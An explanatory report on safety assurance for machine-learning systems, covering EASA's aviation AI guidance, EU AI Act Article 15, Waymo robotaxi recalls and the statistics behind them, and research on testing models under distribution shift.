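EASA classifies aviation AI by how much it leaves to people. Level 1 systems assist a person, Level 2 systems act under a person's oversight, and Level 3 systems may run with little or no human involvement in real time. A runway finder that draws a line on the pilots' display would be Level 1, and one that steers under their supervision would be Level 2. The landing system is one of the worked examples in EASA's guidance for applicants.

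At every level, EASA wants evidence that the system does its job safely within a declared operating domain. According to the agency's summary, this includes robustness tests, controls on how developers choose and label data, and a clear link to the aircraft's safety assessment. The evidence should cover abnormal and edge cases as well as normal ones. EASA also considers it insufficient just to put a human "in the loop". In the low-sun example, the pilots' failure rate averaged 0.1% but reached 10% in the worst conditions.

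EASA funded a research project, Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), on how developers could meet such demands. The project looked for practical methods and tools to show that a model generalises to new data, that a dataset is complete and representative, and that a model is robust. EASA calls these topics central to making assurance practicable. Conventional aviation methods help least with them, because engineers can't derive a learned model's behaviour step by step from written requirements, and that behaviour may change if the operating conditions, data quality or model changes.

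None of the demands has a general pass mark such as 99%. The evidence is supposed to be proportionate to the risk, so each applicant must derive its targets from its own safety assessment, as in the runway example.

### Rules and a standard still in draft

EASA published its first proposed rules on AI trustworthiness, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. They cover systems that assist people or work with them. The comment period closed in March 2026, and EASA had not yet responded to the comments in September, as Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal will adapt the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

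Guidance for Level 3 is at an earlier stage. In June, EASA (2026) released a draft that extends its previous guidance to advanced automation and reinforcement learning, and took comments until 12 August.

The industry's own standard for aircraft systems that contain machine learning is late. A joint committee of two standards bodies, SAE International in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, has worked since 2019 on the document, ARP6983/ED-324, which covers how to develop these systems and show that they are safe. EUROCAE opened a draft for comment in August 2025 (EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025)). That month, slides from SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication. The document is still a draft, and the target is now 31 December 2026, according to EUROCAE's *WG-114*. The committee expects to publish the supporting information and use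 cases in mid-2027.

A company designing a runway system today has detailed guidance and draft rules to work from, but no finished standard to follow.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, requires high-risk systems to reach "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout their life. Makers must declare the accuracy, and how they measured it, in the instructions for use. Systems must also withstand attacks and be as resilient as possible to errors and faults inside the system or in its surroundings. The text, on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, allows makers to achieve robustness through redundancy, including backup and fail-safe plans. Engineers would more often count a backup as resilience, since it limits the harm after a part fails.

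Article 15 contains no numbers. It covers biometric identification, safety parts in many kinds of product and much else, and no single error rate would suit them all. A figure would also mean little without a list of test conditions, since a maker could meet a legal minimum of 99% accuracy by testing mostly on sunny days. The Act leaves the details to technical standards and requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods.

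Those standards are behind schedule, which is one reason the EU postponed the high-risk requirements in July 2026. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), Article 15 applies from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that count as high-risk because of EU product-safety law. All of the Act's rules were originally due to apply by August 2027.

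The AI Act's high-risk requirements reach aviation separately, through Article 108, which amends the EU's civil aviation regulation. When the Commission adopts certain aviation rules on AI safety components, it must take those requirements, including Article 15, "into account" (artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 108*). This duty has applied since 27 July 2026. It originally covered rules under six articles of the aviation regulation, and the July amendment added seven more. Aviation keeps its own authorities and approval procedures (*What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*).

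EASA wrote NPA 2025-07 in response to these requirements. The most important date for a runway system is therefore when EASA finishes its rules, and aviation's existing safety assessments will determine what "appropriate" means.

### Can anyone list every condition?

The whole process depends on the list of conditions, and a serious objection is that nobody can list everything a camera might see. For a conventional part, engineers can list the speeds and temperatures it will meet, because each has a lowest and a highest value. The runway system's domain specifies daylight, visibility and snow, but not tyre marks, a hot-air balloon or a new solar farm beside the runway that reflects like water. Any of these could appear on a clear day at a listed airport, so the aircraft could be inside its domain and still face something new.

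The National Academies largely accept this. They call such settings open worlds, where a system will encounter new situations even within its domain, and say that a specification made of data will always be incomplete. Because the list alone is not enough, they propose that designers catalogue the scenarios they can foresee and specify how conditions may vary within each, and that the system detect novelty and respond cautiously. Engineers would then collect data on whatever was new, retrain the model and verify it again, for as long as the system is in use.

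Novelty detectors, however, can miss unfamiliar inputs. They compare the model's internal representation of a new input with those of familiar ones, and a model learns only the features that its training task required. For example, airports mark a closed runway with large crosses. If every runway in the training data was open, the model may have learned to find the runway's edges and ignore the markings between them. The detector would then not flag a closed runway as unfamiliar.

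Developers can test a detector by hiding some known novelties from it during training, but that works only if future novelties resemble the hidden ones, which nobody can check before deployment. The National Academies list this problem among the main gaps in safety engineering for machine learning. They also find that engineers lack good tools for specifying data and for exposing spurious correlations, and that formal proofs don't scale to large networks. They conclude that learned components are not yet dependable enough for safety-critical work, partly because the statistical methods behind them give rare events too little weight.

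The runway budget shows how complete the list needs to be. Let u be the share of landings with an unlisted condition, and assume the worst, that the model always fails on them. With the satellite check as backup,

dangerous landings from unlisted conditions = u × P(novelty detector misses) × 0.001

If u is one in 2,000 and the detector misses 2% of such cases, the result is one in 100 million, a tenth of the budget. If it misses all of them, the result is five in 10 million, five times the budget. An incomplete list is therefore tolerable when unlisted cases are rare, the detector catches most of them and the backup doesn't depend on the camera.

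Runways are easier than roads in this respect because they have standard markings, a developer can approve them one at a time, and other navigation aids can confirm a runway's location.

A team can estimate u with a simple formula, due to Alan Turing and I. J. Good, for the chance that the next observation will be of a kind not seen before. The formula divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of observations. If the team sorts 10,000 recorded approaches by their conditions and finds five kinds that occur only once, the next approach has about a 0.05% chance of being a new kind. The team can get this figure from recording flights before anyone relies on the guidance. It will be too low if the recordings cover fewer airports and seasons than the system will later operate in.

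## Robotaxis: failures after release and recovery from them

A robotaxi carries passengers with nobody at the wheel and has to deal with whatever is happening on the street, whereas a developer can approve runways one at a time. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs robotaxis in several American cities. US rules require it to describe safety defects in public recall filings, so outsiders can follow what has gone wrong since late 2025, what the company changed and whether the changes worked.

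### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where every driver stops and they take turns. Sometimes a car also sends a request to a remote human agent to confirm that it is making the safest choice.

Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals on the day of the San Francisco outage, according to the company's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. But they sent so many requests for confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and cars waiting for answers added to the traffic jams. Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* reports that videos showed cars stuck at intersections with their hazard lights on.

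So the cars could usually get past a dark signal. Waymo's account doesn't include the number that got stuck, but even a low failure rate could have caused trouble. If 1 crossing in 100 had failed, about 70 cars would have stalled in a city that was already gridlocked.

### When many cars need help at once

If ten remote agents each took 30 seconds to answer a question, to use a hypothetical example, together they could answer 20 a minute. A backlog would form if questions arrived faster than that.

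| | Ordinary day | Power cut | Power cut with half as many questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions per minute | 8 | 30 | 15 |
| Cars waiting after 20 minutes | almost none | 200 | almost none |
| Wait for the next car | almost none | 10 minutes | a few seconds |

During the power cut, the queue grows by ten cars a minute even though the agents work at their usual speed. When the questions drop back to eight a minute, the agents need another 17 minutes to clear the queue. The staffing plan assumed that cars would need help at different times, much as the runway calculation assumed that the monitor and the pilots would fail at different times. That assumption fails in a power cut because every car in the area has the same problem at once.

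Real queues can get worse than this, because a waiting car takes up road space. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith points out that some robotaxis were blocking others. Agents may then have to free the cars in a particular order, which is hard if the system treats each car as independent. Smith also suspects that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests can cause longer delays than the shortage of agents alone would. Waymo has confirmed the backlog but not this explanation.

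As a second fallback that day, Waymo paused the service, told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves. Service resumed a day later. The company then began sending its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross more decisively at traffic lights that had lost power. It also said it was revising its emergency plans and its confirmation rules, which dated from the early days of the service.

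In the last column of the table, halving the number of questions the cars ask cuts the wait from ten minutes to a few seconds, because the agents can keep up. But the cars then make more decisions without a human check. The change also addresses power cuts in particular, and an earthquake would raise different questions. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, told Insurance Journal that the outage was "just a shot across the bow". Koopman and Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road-safety regulator, want extra permit requirements for large fleets to make sure operators can handle large-scale failures.

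Smith would also set a minimum standard for what counts as a safe stop. Waymo classes its system as Level 4 on SAE International's scale, so it should manage failures and stop safely without a driver. Smith says a car that just pauses in a traffic lane, in a way a human driver would not, arguably belongs in Level 3. A company could look for this weakness before release by simulating hundreds of cars that all request help within a few minutes, since testing one car at one dark traffic signal would not reveal it.

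### School buses: one failure with several causes

American drivers generally have to stop and stay stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm. In September 2025, some Waymo cars started driving on too early after stopping or slowing down for these buses. Waymo explained the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US car safety regulator.

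Waymo's software already included features to keep its cars from holding up priority vehicles such as buses. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove off to clear the road.

Engineers identified the problem in October, and Waymo installed a fix on every affected car between 5 and 17 November. On 10 December it filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the fix. The company knew of 12 traffic citations between 25 September and 14 November, and of no collisions. Its cars were driving about two million miles a week that autumn, according to NHTSA, so they received roughly one such citation per 1.2 million miles.

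By late January, the Austin school district had documented 23 illegal passes, and a spokesperson said they had continued after the recall (Education Week, 2026). At least one had a different cause from the fault the recall addressed. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the federal accident investigator NTSB, describes a Waymo car that stopped for a bus in Austin on 12 January and sent a remote agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles passed the same bus, and there was no crash.

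The November fix stopped the software from putting "don't hold up the bus" ahead of "stay stopped". It could not prevent the January incident, in which the car stopped correctly but a human agent gave it the wrong answer. A team that fixes one cause of a failure should therefore retest for the failure itself, here passing a stopped school bus, because it can have other causes. The incident also weakens the case for having the software ask a person whenever it is unsure, as does the power cut, when agents answered too late.

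On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a *recall query* covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles, which examines whether an earlier recall fixed the defect. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the fix. The regulator keeps the total confidential. Waymo says it has greatly improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and has received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

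Most of the incidents came after the fix, so the failures continued, but the fix may still have helped. The faulty software was in wide use for only about two months before Waymo replaced it, and almost a year passed between the fix and the query. If incidents fell from two a week to one, the eight weeks before the fix would produce 16 incidents and the first 20 weeks after it would produce 20. Most would then come after the fix even though the weekly rate had halved. To judge the fix, NHTSA needs to know how many stopped school buses the cars met in each period, as well as how many they passed.

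### Closed freeway lanes and police hand signals

Waymo filed several more recalls in 2026, including one after an empty car met an impassable flooded road in April (NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*). Three others concerned closed freeway lanes and police directing traffic:

| Date filed | Failure | Vehicles | Known events | Remedy at the time of filing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 December 2025 | Passing stopped school buses | 3,067 | 12 citations | New software installed |
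| 17 June 2026 | Entering freeway construction zones | 3,871 | 13 cars | Freeway driving restricted, new software in progress |
| 19 November 2026 | Driving in closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | 11 incidents | Freeway driving suspended |
| 19 November 2026 | Not staying stopped for police hand signals | 4,488 | not given | New software installed |

The June recall followed two groups of incidents, which Waymo describes in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). In April, six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs and into construction zones that road authorities had scheduled. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved its cars' awareness of closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Either the software failed to recognise the construction zone or it gave too much priority to avoiding other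 hazards on the freeway.

Waymo began installing new software on 16 June and returned to freeways on 25 June. But its cars had eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. Another car briefly used the shoulder while trying to overtake police who were slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock. California banned Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its driverless freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety". The company suspended freeway trips nationwide on 18 November, Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With*.

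In *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, Koopman had already argued that Waymo should have investigated after the first Phoenix event on 11 April instead of waiting for five more. One event is weak evidence of how common a failure is, but it is enough reason to look for the cause. The problem's return in October supports Koopman's broader complaint about quick fixes, although the filings don't show whether the autumn incidents had the same causes as those in May.

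In both the school-bus failures and some of the May incidents, the software had to weigh two reasonable aims, such as staying out of a closed lane and avoiding another hazard, and gave priority to the wrong one. A test of whether the software recognises buses and cones would miss this kind of mistake. The cars that drove on too early, for example, had already stopped or slowed for the bus. Testers need scenes in which two rules conflict, with the rule that should take priority decided beforehand.

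Suspending freeway trips narrows the operating domain. Waymo can apply this fallback to the whole fleet at once, and it works whatever the cause of the failure. It does not help with failures on ordinary streets, where the cars still have to obey police officers and stop for school buses.

### How a low crash rate can coexist with repeated failures

Waymo says its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, the latest figure that Rivers reports. In December 2025, when it announced the school-bus recall, the company said it had 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). That amounts to a reduction of about 92%. A comparison of this kind divides crashes by miles driven:

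reduction = 1 − (robotaxi crashes per mile) / (human crashes per mile)

The percentage doesn't show how many crashes it is based on. If human drivers would have had 100 serious crashes over the same distance and the robotaxis had five, the reduction is 95%. But with only five crashes, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 88% to 98%, allowing only for chance, though even 88% would be a large improvement.

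The human figure is harder to get right. Freeways have fewer crashes per mile than city streets, so a human average that includes much freeway driving would make a city robotaxi look worse than it is. People also fail to report many minor crashes to the police, which makes human drivers look safer than they are. But a company can choose where and in what weather its cars operate, and a human average may include conditions they avoid, which could make the robotaxi look better than it is. Outside researchers would need the crash records, the mileage and the human baseline to check Waymo's percentages.

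Fatal crashes are too rare to compare robotaxis with human drivers quickly. If human drivers have about one fatal crash per 100 million miles, which is close to the US average, then by the rule of three a fleet would need to drive 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show that it does better. At two million miles a week, that takes almost three years, and the software changes many times in that time.

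Waymo reported no collisions in the incidents behind the 12 school-bus citations or in the 11 closed-lane incidents, so these failures did not affect its crash rate. Even a serious injury would barely change the average. In the example above, a sixth crash, this time into a child beside a school bus, would lower the reduction from 95% to 94%. Waymo can therefore be right that its cars crash much less than people do, even if the school district is also right that they keep breaking a law that protects children.

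Robotaxis that share software are also more likely than human drivers to repeat each other's mistakes. If one misreads a row of cones, others that reach it may well make the same mistake, as happened with seven cars on 18 May. A defect that is rare per mile can therefore put several cars among construction workers on one night.

The average is most useful to a regulator deciding whether to allow robotaxis at all. If Waymo's figures are roughly right, banning the whole service would probably lead to more injuries, because people would make many of the same trips in cars with human drivers. Repeated failures are more useful for deciding which conditions to exclude and which repairs to demand. California's freeway ban, for example, removed the cars from the roads where the failures kept happening and left the rest of the service running.

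Robotaxis can also be compared with human drivers on a single kind of failure. Before deciding on the school-bus recall, Waymo's safety board looked at how often people illegally pass school buses. Five other drivers did so in the January incident. Even if robotaxis turn out to pass fewer buses illegally than people do, there is good reason to insist on a repair, because one software update can change the behaviour of thousands of robotaxis and nothing comparable exists for human drivers.

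### ControlledShifts: scoring predictions under planned shifts

The school-bus failures began with a change to the part of the software that predicts what other road users will do. Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026), in *CONTROLLEDSHIFTS*, present a way to test such predictions under shifts that the testers plan in advance. They took about 45,000 recorded traffic scenes from a public Waymo dataset. For each of three tests, they held back one unusual kind of scene and trained models on the rest:

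- *Background road users:* the 15% of scenes with the most road users who don't affect what the car should do. The researchers delete these road users from the test scenes, which ideally shouldn't change the predictions for the car.
- *Safety:* the 15% of scenes that score highest for possible danger to the car.
- *Road layout:* scenes with an unusual layout, mostly long, straight roads with few crossings.

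Each model gets a score for *quality* and one for *stability*. Both compare its errors with a reference:

ratio = reference error / model error

score = √(ratio on familiar scenes × ratio on held-back scenes)

The researchers average this score over five error measures and then over the three tests. The reference for quality is a simple model that uses only the car's own past movement. For stability, it is the same type of model trained and tested on a random split of the data. A score above 1 means smaller errors than the reference.

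The model Wayformer predicts six possible paths for each road user. In the safety test, the end of its best path was on average 2.11 metres from the true position on familiar scenes and 2.36 metres on held-back ones. The simple model was off by 10.96 and 11.29 metres. Its error was therefore 5.19 times Wayformer's on familiar scenes and 4.79 times on held-back ones, and these ratios combine to give Wayformer a score of 4.99 on this measure.

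The table gives averages over the three tests, calculated from the published results. The last two columns come from the safety test alone and show how often a predicted path came within 25 centimetres of another road user's actual path.

| Model | Quality | Stability | Predicted collisions, familiar scenes | Predicted collisions, held-back scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple model | 1.00 | 1.03 | 4.9% | 5.3% |
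| AutoBot | 2.28 | 0.84 | 2.2% | 3.2% |
| SceneTransformer | 1.76 | 0.97 | 6.4% | 7.8% |
| Wayformer | 2.80 | 0.95 | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| MTR | 2.24 | 0.99 | 5.5% | 7.0% |

AutoBot has the lowest stability and the largest relative rise in predicted collisions, but it still has the fewest predicted collisions. Navarro and colleagues warn that relative decline alone can be misleading. Wayformer has the best quality score but more predicted collisions than the simple model. Four of the five measures behind the score depend on distance from the true path, so they can outweigh a poor result on the fifth, which is most closely related to safety. A team choosing a model for a car should look at the collision figures separately.

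The stability score can also exceed 1 even when a model gets worse under the shift. Wayformer scored 1.03 in the safety test, although it had 27% more predicted collisions on held-back scenes than on familiar ones. Removing the dangerous scenes from the training data leaves easier familiar scenes, and doing better on those raises a model's score.

The researchers trained each model once per test and attribute all the differences to the planned shifts. The experiments by D'Amour and colleagues suggest that some of the smaller differences could come from the random seed instead. The models are research models, so the results don't directly show how the software in Waymo's cars would perform. But a developer could add a similar test for closed lanes by holding back every scene with cones and training on the rest, if the recordings contain enough scenes with cones.

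### Counterfactual tests of shifts that have already happened

*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) starts from changes that a deployed model is already facing, rather than from shifts planned in advance. The team running the model usually has no labels for the new data yet, and it may not know whether the world has changed or only the way the system records it. If a car's camera images become blurred, for example, the cause could be rain or a dirty lens, and the team needs to clean the lens only in the second case.

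Their method recreates the current conditions on older data with known answers:

1. Identify any fault in how the system now records its inputs, and apply the same fault to the old data.
2. Give each old example a weight, so that the mix of conditions matches the current mix. The weight is the condition's share of the new data divided by its share of the old data. Use only information that the fault has not affected.
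3. Run the model on the altered data and compare its answers with the known ones. This estimates its current accuracy.
4. Repeat the test without the fault. The difference in accuracy is the estimated gain from repairing it.

In an invented example of a camera with a dirty lens, rain makes up 10% of the old data and 40% of the new data.

| | Clean lens | Dirty lens | Gain from cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|
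| Accuracy in dry weather | 98% | 96% | 2 points |
| Accuracy in rain | 90% | 70% | 20 points |
| Average with 10% rain | 97.2% | 93.4% | 3.8 points |
| Average with 40% rain | 94.8% | 85.6% | 9.2 points |

A team that tested the dirty lens on the old mix of weather would underestimate the benefit of cleaning by more than half. If the team reweighted for rain but left out the dirt, it would estimate accuracy at 94.8%, when the true figure is 85.6%.

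Leest and colleagues tested the method on tables such as customer, loan and taxi-trip records, to which they added faults. In one experiment, models predicted which customers would cancel a music subscription while some input data was missing. Assuming that the models' accuracy had not changed gave estimates that were off by an average of 13.5 percentage points. Recreating only the missing data reduced this error to 12.3 points, recreating only the change in customers reduced it to 4.5, and recreating both reduced it to about 3. Recreating both usually gave the most accurate estimates, though not for every dataset and measure.

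The method can also show which repair to make first. In a simulated 12-week run with five faults, one fault affected a substantial share of the customer records in week 6, but repairing it would have helped little, and a changed payment code mattered more. An alarm based only on the amount of altered data could have led engineers to work on the wrong problem first.

In week 8, however, cancellations nearly doubled from the week before, and the method missed a sharp fall in performance. Reweighting old examples works only if the relation between inputs and answers stays the same within each condition and the old data contains that condition. A fleet that has never recorded a citywide power cut has no examples of one to reweight. The main experiments also assumed that engineers had already identified every fault, and none involved images or driving.
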